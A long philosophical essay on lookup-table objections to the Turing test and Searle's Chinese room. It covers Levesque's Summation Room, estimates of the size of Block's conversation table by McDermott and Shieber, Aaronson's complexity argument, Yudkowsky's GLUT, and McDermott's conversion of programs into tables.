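Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), in the "Reflections" they published with their reprint of Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*, complain that he hides the size of what he asks readers to imagine. Working through even a limited program of the time by hand would take days, if not weeks or months. Searle moves, without remarking on the difference, from such a program to one that passes the Turing test. The second program's instructions would fill millions or billions of pages, which nobody could memorize. Hofstadter and Dennett believe that a reader who kept this in mind would attribute nearly all the understanding to the pages and almost none to the man.

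Hofstadter and Dennett were themselves careless about the amount of paper in the room. They quoted Searle as writing "a few slips of paper" when he had written "bits of paper", and Searle accused them of fabricating a quotation. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted the misquotation but denied that it was deliberate.

The man would also be very slow. Dennett cites an estimate that the brain carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation a second, the man would need about 32 million years to do what a brain does in one second. The frequency of the hand-held magnet happens to be lower than that of visible light by about the same factor.

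Dennett argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence because a creature has to work out what is happening in time to act on it. He imagines two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Only the faster machine could guide a body through the world, so he would be willing to call only that machine a mind. He does not think high speed produces a mysterious new property, because the slower machine would do equally well if the rest of the world slowed down to match.

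This is a good point about practical intelligence but a weaker one about understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that extreme slowness rules out thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia adds that meeting beings who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

An example from the philosopher John Haugeland is a further challenge to Searle. A woman's neurons can no longer signal to one another, so a tiny and very fast demon does it for them, tickling each neuron at the right moment. Searle agrees that she still understands, because her neurons keep their causal powers and only need help. Hofstadter and Dennett then enlarge her brain to the size of the Earth and slow the demon to a human pace. The demon is now much like the man in the room, following a vast set of instructions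 that mean nothing to him.

Searle can answer that the woman has neurons and the room has only paper. But then the demon's ignorance doesn't matter, and it is unclear why the man's should. The argument would rest on the claim that paper is the wrong material, which the story of the room was meant to support.

### Levesque's Summation Room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Levesque asks what the man would learn by memorizing the book. Some books would certainly teach him Chinese, such as a large English–Chinese manual with instructions to translate each message, think of a reply and translate it back. Searle needs a book that would produce equally good replies without teaching the man any Chinese. Levesque thinks no such book could exist. Since nobody knew what a complete book for Chinese would look like, he argues from a simpler task.

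A person who cannot add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return the sum of each list. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then to the section that matches the second, and continues through the list until he reaches a printed answer, which he copies. Levesque says that this is no more adding than phoning a friend for the answer would be.

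Book A is a lookup table for sums, as Block's tape is for conversations. Each of the twenty numbers can take 10¹⁰ values, so it needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table could be smaller if the person sorted each list first, since the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, but it would still need more than 10¹⁸¹ entries.

Levesque considers a partial version of the book with 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what anyone could store in 2009. The chance that it contains a randomly chosen list is 10²⁰ divided by 10²⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸⁰. If someone had tried a billion random lists every second since the Big Bang, the book would almost certainly have contained none of them. But if the examiner always took the lists from the same workbook instead of choosing them at random, a very small Book A could contain every answer needed.

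Book B is closer to a pamphlet. It contains a 10 × 10 table that gives the sum of any two digits, written with two digits from 00 to 18, and four procedures:

1. To combine two digits, find the row for one and the column for the other, and read off the entry.
2. To combine a digit with a three-digit number, look up the digit with the number's last digit. Keep the second digit of the entry as the new last digit. Look up its first digit with the number's middle digit, and carry on in the same way to the left.
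3. To deal with a column of digits, start with a three-digit running number and combine it with each digit in turn by procedure 2.
4. To deal with a whole list, take the columns from right to left, starting with 000. After each column, write down the last digit of the running number and begin the next column with the other two digits, with a zero in front. After the leftmost column, write down all three digits.

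The same steps work on a shorter list, such as 47, 85 and 96. The right-hand column is 7, 5 and 6, and the left-hand column is 4, 8 and 9.

| Column | Digit | Running number before | Lookups for the last and middle digits | Running number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 000 | 7 and 0 give 07; 0 and 0 give 00 | 007 |
| Right | 5 | 007 | 5 and 7 give 12; 1 and 0 give 01 | 012 |
| Right | 6 | 012 | 6 and 2 give 08; 0 and 1 give 01 | 018 |
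| Left | 4 | 001 | 4 and 1 give 05; 0 and 0 give 00 | 005 |
| Left | 8 | 005 | 8 and 5 give 13; 1 and 0 give 01 | 013 |
| Left | 9 | 013 | 9 and 3 give 12; 1 and 1 give 02 | 022 |

A third lookup, for the first digit, gives 00 every time in this example. After the right-hand column the person writes down 8 and starts the next column with 001. After the left-hand column he writes 022 in front of the 8, which makes 0228, the correct sum of 47, 85 and 96. For twenty ten-digit numbers he needs 600 lookups (three for each of 200 digits), all in a table of 100 entries.

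Book C falls between these two. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which again takes 10²⁰ entries. The person keeps a running total and uses the device to add each number to it. Whenever a sum has an eleventh digit, he notes that digit on scrap paper and continues with the other ten. At the end he uses the noted digits to work out the beginning of the final total.

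The device has as many entries as the partial Book A that fails on practically every random list, yet with Book C's instructions it gives the right answer for all 10²⁰⁰ lists. Levesque concludes that the person using it is adding, though in an unusual way. He treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in a number system with 10¹⁰ digits. People who add in base ten memorize a 10 × 10 table, and they would need only a 2 × 2 table in binary. So someone can memorize a large table and still be adding, as long as he breaks the problem into parts and combines their answers. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single lookup would be enough, and Levesque would not say that a person who had memorized the device's contents could add.

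### Has the person learned to add?

Levesque says that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add, since schools teach addition in much the same way. Strictly, the person can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque calls it a "courtesy" to credit him with addition in general, which he justifies because another page or so would extend Book B to any list. No one could extend Book A that way. The person can add even if he has never heard of addition, just as someone who speaks French can speak Alice's first language, if that is French, without knowing that it is hers.

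This seems right about the ability, but Searle would not accept that having it means the person understands sums. He says his adding machine understands nothing, and that a computer that prints "4" when someone types in "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. Suppose Book B used ten unfamiliar shapes in place of the digits. The person could return the right shapes for any list, but he could not use the method to work out how many chairs to put out for three groups of guests, because he wouldn't know that the shapes stood for numbers.

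Levesque begins by saying that he does not need to distinguish between speaking a language, understanding what is said and being intelligent. Ignoring these differences does no harm when the question is whether someone can produce sums, but it matters a great deal for Chinese, because Searle grants that the man produces perfect replies and denies only that he understands them.

Levesque also argues that nobody could produce the sums by a clever method other than addition. Once the complete table is too large to store, the only alternative is to split the numbers, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition if it worked for all lists, however strange it looked. Similarly, a multiplication method published in 1962 hardly resembles the school method, and its number of steps grows roughly as n^1.58 for n-digit numbers instead of n², but it is still multiplication.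 This usage is sensible, but it makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition, because it counts every compact, general method of producing sums as addition. Searle would reject a similar definition of understanding Chinese.

### From sums to Chinese

Levesque puts the burden of proof on Searle. The Summation Room requires only a twelve-character answer to one 200-character message, and even that is too much for a lookup table. An unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complex, so Levesque asks why anyone should think it would be easier to fake.

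Conversation is in some ways easier than addition to handle with a table. Many different replies to a remark are acceptable, and a vague one often passes, whereas a sum must be right in every digit. Levesque mentions a speaker who could pass for a fanatical baseball fan by saying nothing but "I love the Yankees!" People also tend to open conversations in similar ways and ask many of the same questions. A store of common exchanges would therefore do much better at conversation than a partial Book A does at random sums, at least for a while. Levesque responds by requiring that the conversation be unrestricted and as long as necessary, which makes the size of a conversation table crucial.

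Even if a table is impossible, whatever works instead may not understand. Anyone can read Book B and recognize ordinary arithmetic in it, but in 2009 Levesque could only "wave our hands" about a book for Chinese. Language models now converse in Chinese, and a person with enough time could carry out their calculations on paper, but reading their billions of parameters doesn't reveal what method they implement. Researchers have made more progress in identifying the methods used by small networks that learn to add.

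Levesque's argument works well against anyone who thinks Searle's room contains a phrase book. It is much weaker against Searle's own argument, which allows the man any program. Searle's defenders can agree that Book A is impossible and that Book B teaches addition, but still say that a man who memorized an equally ingenious program for Chinese would be like the person who adds with unfamiliar shapes. They can also point out that Levesque's example of a book that teaches Chinese relies on translation into English, which the man already understands. Levesque admits that AI would need a book that teaches Chinese as a first language.

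The philosopher Tim Crane, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that if the man had memorized the rules and begun to act among Chinese people, he would probably realize before long what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but it concedes part of Searle's argument, because Crane concludes that thinking cannot be symbol manipulation alone.

Dennett reports that Searle thought even a robot that coped with the world as well as a person does might be a "total zombie", with no mental life at all. Dennett infers that Searle's real subject is consciousness, not the meaning of symbols. If Searle's defenders hold that understanding requires a conscious experience that need not affect what anyone says or does, they may well be right that the man in the room lacks it, but they must also accept that no conversation with a machine could show whether the machine has it.

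## How large a conversation table would be, and what that lets a test show

Block's machine only has to be logically possible in order to refute a definition. But whether anyone should suspect a real machine of being a table depends on how large the table would have to be. Published estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude because they rest on different assumptions about what the judge may type, but none of the tables would fit in the universe.

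### Counting the conversations

Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. If any of these sentences can follow any other, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. This overcounts the sensible conversations, since most sentences are not sensible replies to most others. The tree version avoids the problem by storing one reply to each remark, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's fifty sentences. On Block's figures, it would have (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

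McDermott counts the possible inputs at a single node, a point in the tree where it is the judge's turn to type. With a limit of 500 characters and 95 characters to choose from, there are 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so he limits the judge to 85 words, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a small allowance for invented names and punctuation. He estimates that this leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ inputs. Choosing 85 words from the list already gives 10,000⁸⁵, or 10³⁴⁰, possibilities.

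He compares this with the volume of the observable universe, about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes. A Planck volume is a cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and trying to store anything in a smaller space would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. Even with one reply in every Planck volume, the observable universe could not hold the replies to the judge's opening remark.

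McDermott gives a total of about 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰ nodes for an interview of 50 exchanges. His own figure of 10³⁶⁷ for one node gives about 10¹⁸,³⁵⁰, since 367 × 50 = 18,350. The corrected tree is 10⁸⁵⁰ times larger, but this doesn't change his conclusion.

A programmer could shrink the tree with simple devices. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio, Fred and every other possible name. A program could instead store the name and insert it when the judge asks, so one branch would serve for every name. McDermott rules out such devices because a table that uses them is no longer exhaustive. He also doubts that they would shrink the tree much. To shrink it substantially, he argues, someone would have to work out how grammar, meaning and changes of topic interact, which is ordinary AI research.

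His rule is fair for testing what lookup alone could achieve. Storing a name is a small rule that works for names nobody listed, just as carrying a digit works for sums nobody listed. A machine with enough such rules might pass the test, but then the rules would explain its success, and Block's verdict on the table would not settle whether the machine was intelligent.

### How long a test a table could pass

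The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asks how long a test the largest possible table could pass. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, arrived at less than a minute. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. The derivation has four steps:

1. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. Someone who has followed the conversation so far is then about as uncertain of the next word as if choosing among 2⁵ = 32 equally likely words. At 200 words a minute, speech carries β = 5 × 200 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7 bits a second.
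2. After t seconds there are about 2^(βt) different ways the conversation could have gone. Each extra second multiplies the number by 2^16.7, or about 100,000.
3. The table needs at least one bit for each of them. A spherical store of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them.
4. The table fits only if 2^(βt) is no greater than αr³. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t ≤ log₂(αr³) ÷ β.

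Shieber first supposes that the store fills the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume. He assumes a somewhat smaller universe than McDermott does and calculates that it would hold about 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 608, and dividing by 16.7 gives between 36 and 37 seconds of conversation. Because of the logarithm, a larger universe would add little time. A universe ten times older would have a thousand times the volume, but the table would cover only another 0.6 seconds.

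A table of that size would also be useless in conversation, because a reply stored at its edge would take billions of years to arrive. For every entry to be able to reach the judge before the test ends, the table's radius in light-seconds cannot exceed the length of the test in seconds. A table with a radius of 36.6 light-seconds could pass a test of at most 27.2 seconds. Reducing the radius to 27.2 light-seconds lowers the limit to 27.1 seconds, and repeating this step barely changes it. The limit no longer depends on the age of the universe.

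| Store | Density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring delays | One bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
| The largest store whose signals arrive in time | One bit per Planck volume | 27 seconds |
| The size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius | A terabit (10¹² bits) per cubic centimetre | Under 6 seconds |

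One bit per Planck volume is far too high an estimate. Work on quantum gravity suggests that a region's surface area, not its volume, limits how much information it can hold, which lowers the 27-second figure to about 18 seconds. Block had suggested that his machine might be physically possible, because if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides.

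In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…* (2015), Shieber says that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds" and that he assumes only the laws of physics. This is slightly overstated, because physics gives a limit of 18 to 27 seconds, and "a few seconds" requires a further assumption about storage technology. Every version of the limit also relies on estimates of how much information English carries and how fast people talk.

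At 200 words a minute, the 27-second limit is 90 words, which a slow typist might spread over several minutes. In Block's tree only the judge's words create new branches, so a machine that did half the talking could last about twice as long. But no adjustment of this kind comes close to covering an hour of speech, which carries 60,000 bits at Shieber's rate and so allows 2⁶⁰,⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸,⁰⁰⁰, possible conversations.

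### What a passed test is evidence for

A judge can try only a few conversations, but Block's definition concerns what the machine would say in all of them. To draw conclusions about all conversations from those few, Shieber borrows the interactive proof from theoretical computer science. In such a proof, a verifier puts random challenges to a prover and accepts a small, known chance of being wrong.

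For example, suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines differ in structure, and Victoria has no practical way to check. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the labels on its dots, shows Peter the result and asks which network she picked. If the networks differ, he can work out the answer, given enough computing power. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no clue and he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

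The same arithmetic applies to a table. If it covers a fraction f of all possible questions and the judge picks n questions independently and at random, the probability that it has an answer to all n is fⁿ. A table that covers half of all possible questions therefore also has about one chance in a million of having an answer to all twenty questions a judge picks.

Shieber's calculation allows for mistakes, because people don't always reply sensibly either. He credits a machine with a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks, and he has the judge require success on three-quarters of a random sample. A machine without the capacity passes a sample of k sequences with probability below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 and 1 in 10²⁷ for a sample of 1,000. For 300 he prints 1 in 10¹⁰, but his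 formula gives about 1 in 140 million. At that rate, if everyone on Earth took the test without having the capacity, a few dozen would pass, where Shieber expected none.

Passing a conversation test shows that a machine can converse, and the limit on storage makes it evidence about how the machine does so. If its makers know the 300 test conversations in advance, the machine needs to store only those 300. Covering even half of all possible hour-long conversations would take about 10¹⁸,⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the universe has room for at most about 10¹⁸³ bits. The largest table that could exist would cover less than one part in 10¹⁷,⁸⁰⁰ of the possible conversations, so it would almost certainly fail on a single random one. A machine that passes such a test must be doing something other than retrieving whole replies.

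This reasoning works only if the judge samples from the whole range of possible conversations, and real judges don't. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten questions people ask come from a stock of a million. A table that stored answers to those million questions could then answer ten questions in a row about a third of the time. Evidence that a machine isn't looking up stored answers comes from questions nobody would expect, and a long run of predictable ones adds little.

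The machine's makers must also not know the questions in advance. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a researcher keeps to a line of conversation that the program handles well. A spectator, or someone who reads the transcript later, cannot tell this from a fair test. Only the person who chose the questions knows that they were random and secret, so that person gets much better evidence from the result than anyone else does.

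The machine also cannot have outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters.

The limit on storage is physical rather than logical, so it does not rescue the definition that Block attacked. Shieber agrees, but still concludes that the objection from memorizing machines is "invalid". His conclusion is right only if the objection is that a machine that passes the test might, for all anyone knows, be a table.

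Shieber also admits that he has answered only this one argument, and that another argument against Turing's test might succeed. Ruling out a table does not rule out any other method, including methods that store a great deal and combine it by rules that nobody would call thought.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

The number of possible conversations is so large because it grows exponentially with their length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why computer scientists treat the gap between polynomial and exponential growth as almost a difference in kind. They ask how the time or memory a method needs increases with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if it is like 2ⁿ. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² steps, while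 a table of all the products has 10²ⁿ entries. Going from 10 digits to 20 raises the steps from 100 to 400 and the entries from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰. Aaronson compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

The distinction is only a rough guide to what is practical. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰, although the first is exponential and the second polynomial. But computer scientists rarely encounter such cases.

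Aaronson uses the lookup table against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer could match a human mathematician. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a finite amount of information, which Aaronson generously puts at no more than 10²⁰ bits, so a finite table like Block's could cover any such exchange. Someone who thinks computers can never pass Turing's test therefore has to argue that any program able to pass would need time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the conversation, and so could do little better than the table. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim. Language models have since made it look less likely, because they hold long conversations with a fixed number of parameters.

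Some of Searle's critics rely on the same distinction. Like Levesque, they object that the giant table could not exist. They say that if a compact, efficient program conversed as well as the table, its compactness would need an explanation that mentions concepts, learning, reasoning and whatever else one expects to find in a mind.

Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is wary because it seems to imply that, of two programs that say exactly the same things, the polynomial one would be sentient and the exponential one would not, because their sizes grow differently. He says that this flatters his "complexity-theoretic pride", but he is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

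His caution seems right. The reply to Searle relies on compactness being a sign that a program contains concepts and reasoning, which is plausible. The claim that compactness itself makes a program sentient is much stranger. A rate of growth also describes a method applied to longer and longer conversations, so a table made for exactly one hour doesn't have one. Aaronson doubts whether it makes sense to extend Turing's test to arbitrarily long conversations, since people cannot converse forever.

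### Compactness as part of the definition

In papers from 1997 and 1998, David Dowe and Alan Hájek nevertheless proposed an additional requirement for any machine that takes Turing's test. As McDermott describes it, the program must be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Block's machine would be too large to meet this requirement.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives the idea a formula. It defines a system's "intelligence density" as log N ÷ C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Roughly, the density measures how many different things a system can do for each bit needed to describe it.

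A table with m entries of b bits each has N = m and C = mb, so its density is log₂ m ÷ (mb). A table of the 100 products of single digits, at about 7 bits each, has a density of 6.6 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. A table of all the products of numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and a density of about 0.0002. Choi estimates that the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the small table it relies on. Its density rises from about 0.017 for two-digit numbers to about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, because the description stays the same while the number of possible problems grows.

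Choi then applies the formula to Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words. Suppose the table stores a reply of about 1,300 bits for each. The logarithm of the number of entries is also about 1,300, so the density is about 1,300 ÷ (1,300 × 10⁴⁰⁰), or 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The density would be even lower for longer conversations.

Choi cares less about the density at any one size than about how it changes. A system "knows" a domain if its outputs increase without limit while its description stays fixed, and it memorizes if the description has to grow along with the outputs. This captures the contrast between repeated addition and the multiplication table well, but it also has some odd consequences. For example, a circuit that adds fixed-width numbers does not know addition, in Choi's sense, because wider numbers need a bigger circuit.

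A more serious difficulty is that the formula ignores whether the outputs are correct. Choi concedes that a source of truly random output technically meets the criterion, and he excludes it only by a separate requirement of correctness. The density is also low for a brain or a language model, because each takes so many bits to describe, and at a given size a short multiplication program can easily score higher than both. Choi accepts this as a consequence of their breadth. He says that brains and language models both know their domains, since each has a fixed description and can keep producing new outputs. But a critic of language models will ask whether the outputs stay correct as the tasks get longer and less familiar, which the formula does not measure.

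### Avoiding the explosion or postponing it

Block had anticipated proposals of this kind. Daniel Dennett suggested one to him at a conference in 1978, in line with a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Under the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies in a way that averts such an explosion.

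Block replies that this concedes psychologism, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. Dowe and Hájek's requirement does the same, as does Choi's formula, in which C describes the machine rather than its behaviour. Shieber accepts the point but argues that, if storage is limited, a judge can tell from the replies alone whether the machine meets the condition.

Block also thinks "averts" is ambiguous. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, the definition may exclude people. Human thinking may well use methods whose demands grow exponentially with the length of the problem, but everyday problems are short enough for these methods to work. Many AI programs succeed this way, and nobody has shown that brains work differently.

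Block thinks a version of his own machine might avert the explosion, if "averts" means only postponing it for long enough. The programmers could use the tree instead of the list and restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also aim for a machine that does only as well as most people, since people in a long test misread sentences, get bored, ramble and complain about the test. Such a machine might manage with a relatively small set of trees and some of the tricks that ELIZA used.

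The size estimates make this half of the dilemma much weaker than the other. Even if McDermott's judge had only 850 words to choose from, there would be 850⁸⁵, or about 10²⁴⁹, ways to fill 85 places, which is more than the number of Planck volumes in the universe. Halving the information in each word would only double Shieber's limit, from 27 seconds to less than a minute. Only the tricks could make a large difference, and a machine that succeeded mostly through tricks would no longer be the one that Block showed to be unintelligent. The danger of excluding people remains, however, for any definition that requires polynomial growth at every length.

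Block's last objection is that the amendment is ad hoc, so another counterexample may always turn up, and he offers one. In his example, a computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how they move, including how the light from a screen affects your typing fingers, and uses the result to control a robot that does whatever you would do. To run for a decade instead of an hour, it only has to keep solving the same equations, so there need be no exponential explosion. The machine might be impossible to build for other reasons. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because when you do philosophy, it calculates the paths of particles in order to mimic you.

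This example avoids the objection about growth, but the verdict that the simulation is unintelligent is much less secure than the same verdict about the table. Nothing in the table corresponds to working out a reply, whereas the simulation contains a counterpart of every event in your brain, in the right order, and many people would say this is enough for it to work things out as you do. Block says only that such devices are "arguably" unintelligent and that his case is incomplete.

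He makes a similar claim about a robot whose computer uses a complete psychological theory of you to deduce what you would say. He supports it by imagining the computer replaced with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your mind. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, this person deduces that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. This resembles Searle's room, and the reply that the man is only part of the system applies to both. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about this robot went too far.

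## Turning a thinking program into a table

In Block's story, people write the machine's replies. If a thinking program wrote them instead, it would be less obvious that the finished table does not think. McDermott argues that a table made out of an intelligent program would be as intelligent as the program. By contrast, the neuroscientist Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that a table cannot be conscious, and therefore that a language model with the same outputs is not conscious either.

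### Where the answers come from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) asks how such a table could come to exist. His example is a giant lookup table (the "GLUT" of the title) that controls a human body and has an entry for every possible sensory input. The body would behave exactly like a person, even writing papers about its inner life, but it seems that it would have no experience. That would make it a kind of zombie, though unlike the classic zombie of philosophy, it would not be a physical duplicate of a person.

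Almost every possible table contains gibberish. Suppose a table covers only 100 questions, and one in ten of the possible replies to each question is sensible. Someone who filled it in at random would have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting a sensible table. Yudkowsky's rule is that anyone who assumes something so improbable has to explain where the improbability came from. The obvious answer is that someone took a computational description of a human brain, ran it on every possible input and recorded the outputs. In that case, the table produces talk about consciousness because a conscious process produced its entries. He compares the table to a mobile phone transmitting a philosopher's talk about consciousness.

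He then considers ways to avoid this answer. Suppose a random device prints all possible tables and someone picks out one that talks like a person. The selection then explains the talk, and whatever was able to make it is probably conscious. If a philosopher instead stipulates that the right table came up by luck, the philosopher's own mind has picked it out by specifying which table the story needs. But if someone really did draw the table by chance, Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs".

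By his argument, then, a mind was involved in making the table, but the table itself has none. Block would agree that the table has no mind, since he thought a table made by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one that people wrote. Yudkowsky adds that if a chatbot remixes human discussions of consciousness, the people who wrote those discussions were conscious, whether or not the chatbot is.

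One reader disagreed in the comment *Otherwise even a GLUT would be conscious, right?*, pointing out that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that could perhaps simulate the whole universe, also works from a table. But a Turing machine repeatedly consults a short table of instructions and writes intermediate results on a tape, while the giant table stores only finished answers. Levesque's two books for adding numbers differ in the same way.

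### McDermott's ground rules

McDermott sets three rules for discussing the table. It must be exhaustive, which rules out space-saving tricks such as storing the judge's name. People must not have built it by acting out every conversation. And everyone must leave open the possibility that a computer program could model a human mind.

McDermott defends the second rule with a series of cases. In the first, an actor sits at a keyboard and answers the judge as Aunt Bertha would, which is plainly cheating. In the next, 10³⁶⁷ actors each record a reply to a different remark the judge might make, and the judge receives the one that fits. The troupe then records two exchanges ahead, then three, and so on until it has recorded the entire tree before the interview begins. McDermott says that in all these cases the judge is communicating with the actors after a delay, and that no delay is long enough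 to change this. He cites the philosopher Richard Purtill, who likewise complained in 1971 that if people wrote the computer's answers, the judge is only guessing which human answers came through a computer.

This series has a boundary at the point where the actors have recorded the whole tree, regardless of the length of the delay. While they are only two or three exchanges ahead, they still use the judge's remarks to choose which branches to work on. Once the tree is complete, nothing the judge types can affect them. Block relied on this difference to distinguish his machine from a two-way radio.

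The third rule covers beliefs, desires and reasoning but not conscious experience, which the model might lack. McDermott argues that if no program could model a mind, no program could pass Turing's test, and asking whether one that passed was intelligent would be as pointless as asking about the fuel consumption of a perpetual-motion machine. Searle would reject the rule, because he thinks a program could pass the test without understanding anything. McDermott replies that if Searle is right, Searle's argument already applies to every program, so the table is unnecessary.

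### Every hour-long program has a tree

A computer that runs for an hour can pass through only a finite number of states. If its program models a person, it will almost certainly never repeat a state, if only because it keeps a record of what has been said. A diagram of all the states it could reach, with an arrow for each remark the judge might make, is therefore a tree like Block's.

McDermott infers that we can't tell from the tree alone what kind of machine it describes. One point on the tree might stand for a pattern of bits recording that Bertha's husband is called Herb and that the judge has mentioned the weather. The step to the next point might be a long piece of reasoning, so a machine with such a tree could be as sophisticated as any program.

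This is correct, but it does not help Block's machine, because Block specified that it gets from one point to the next by comparing the judge's letters with the entries on a tape. McDermott therefore needs a second argument, in which he converts an intelligent program into a machine of that kind.

### Unrolling a program

The conversion extends a technique called loop unrolling. A loop is a set of instructions that a program repeats. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, sometimes write out several repetitions in full. The program then runs faster because the computer checks less often whether to repeat the loop.

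A very small program shows how far this can go. It keeps a running total, which starts at 0. Twice, it reads a number from the user, who may type only 1, 2 or 3, adds it to the total and prints the result. Someone can turn it into a table as follows:

1. Write the instructions out twice, so that nothing repeats.
2. After the first "read a number", make three branches, one for each number the user might type.
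3. Within a branch, both the number and the old total are now known. Do the addition in advance and keep only the answer. In the branch for 2, "add the number to the total and print it" becomes "print 2".
4. Do the same for the second number inside each branch. In the branch for 2 followed by 3, the instruction becomes "print 5".
5. Flatten the branches into a list of tests, such as "if the first number was 2 and the second was 3, print 5".

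The finished list has three entries for the first number and nine for the second:

| First number | First reply | Second reply, after 1 | Second reply, after 2 | Second reply, after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The list gives the same replies as the program, but it contains no addition and no running total. Allowing a third number would raise the number of entries from 12 to 39. The program would only need "twice" changed to "three times".

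McDermott converts a model of Aunt Bertha into a table. Her program has a knowledge base that stores her beliefs and a loop that reads a remark, works out a reply and updates the knowledge base. He subtracts the time each exchange must take from the hour, so that every branch ends. If the program uses random numbers, he draws them in advance. For each possible remark, the conversion computes the model's reaction, saves the reply, its timing and the updated knowledge base, then moves to the next round of remarks.

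When a branch runs out of time, the conversion discards its knowledge base. The table then has no stored belief that her husband is called Herb, only the reply "Herb" in each of the vast number of entries where the judge has just asked for his name.

### Does the intelligence survive?

The program's replies never change during the conversion, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the program had, and that if Bertha was a mathematician, the table is as sharp as she was. He thinks people find this absurd because they picture a clerk looking things up and judge the clerk instead of the table. On his account, the table can remember that the judge set three arithmetic problems but can never remember looking up a reply, just as people have no memory of the signals that pass between parts of their brains.

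McDermott calls the steps of the conversion "meaning-preserving transformations". For a compiler, a change preserves meaning if the program's outputs stay the same. He and Block disagree about whether such a change also preserves mental states. If a mental state depends partly on how a system produces its replies, a change that removes that process may remove the mental state too.

Unrolling the small adding program into a table removes the stored total that connects its replies. Typing 1 and then 2 leaves the program with the same total as typing 2 and then 1, so the stored 3 explains both replies. In the table these are separate entries, and someone could change one to 7 without affecting the other. Starting the total at 10 would change all twelve of the program's replies at once, but in the table someone would have to rewrite every entry. The table records the additions, much as a printed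 table of logarithms records its makers' calculations.

The intelligence may disappear gradually, so that no single step has to be decisive. If someone unrolls only the first turn of the adding program, it retrieves its first reply and works out its second, so it still adds, but less than before. Each turn that someone unrolls moves more of the work from the conversation to the preparation, until the program only has to find the right entry during the conversation.

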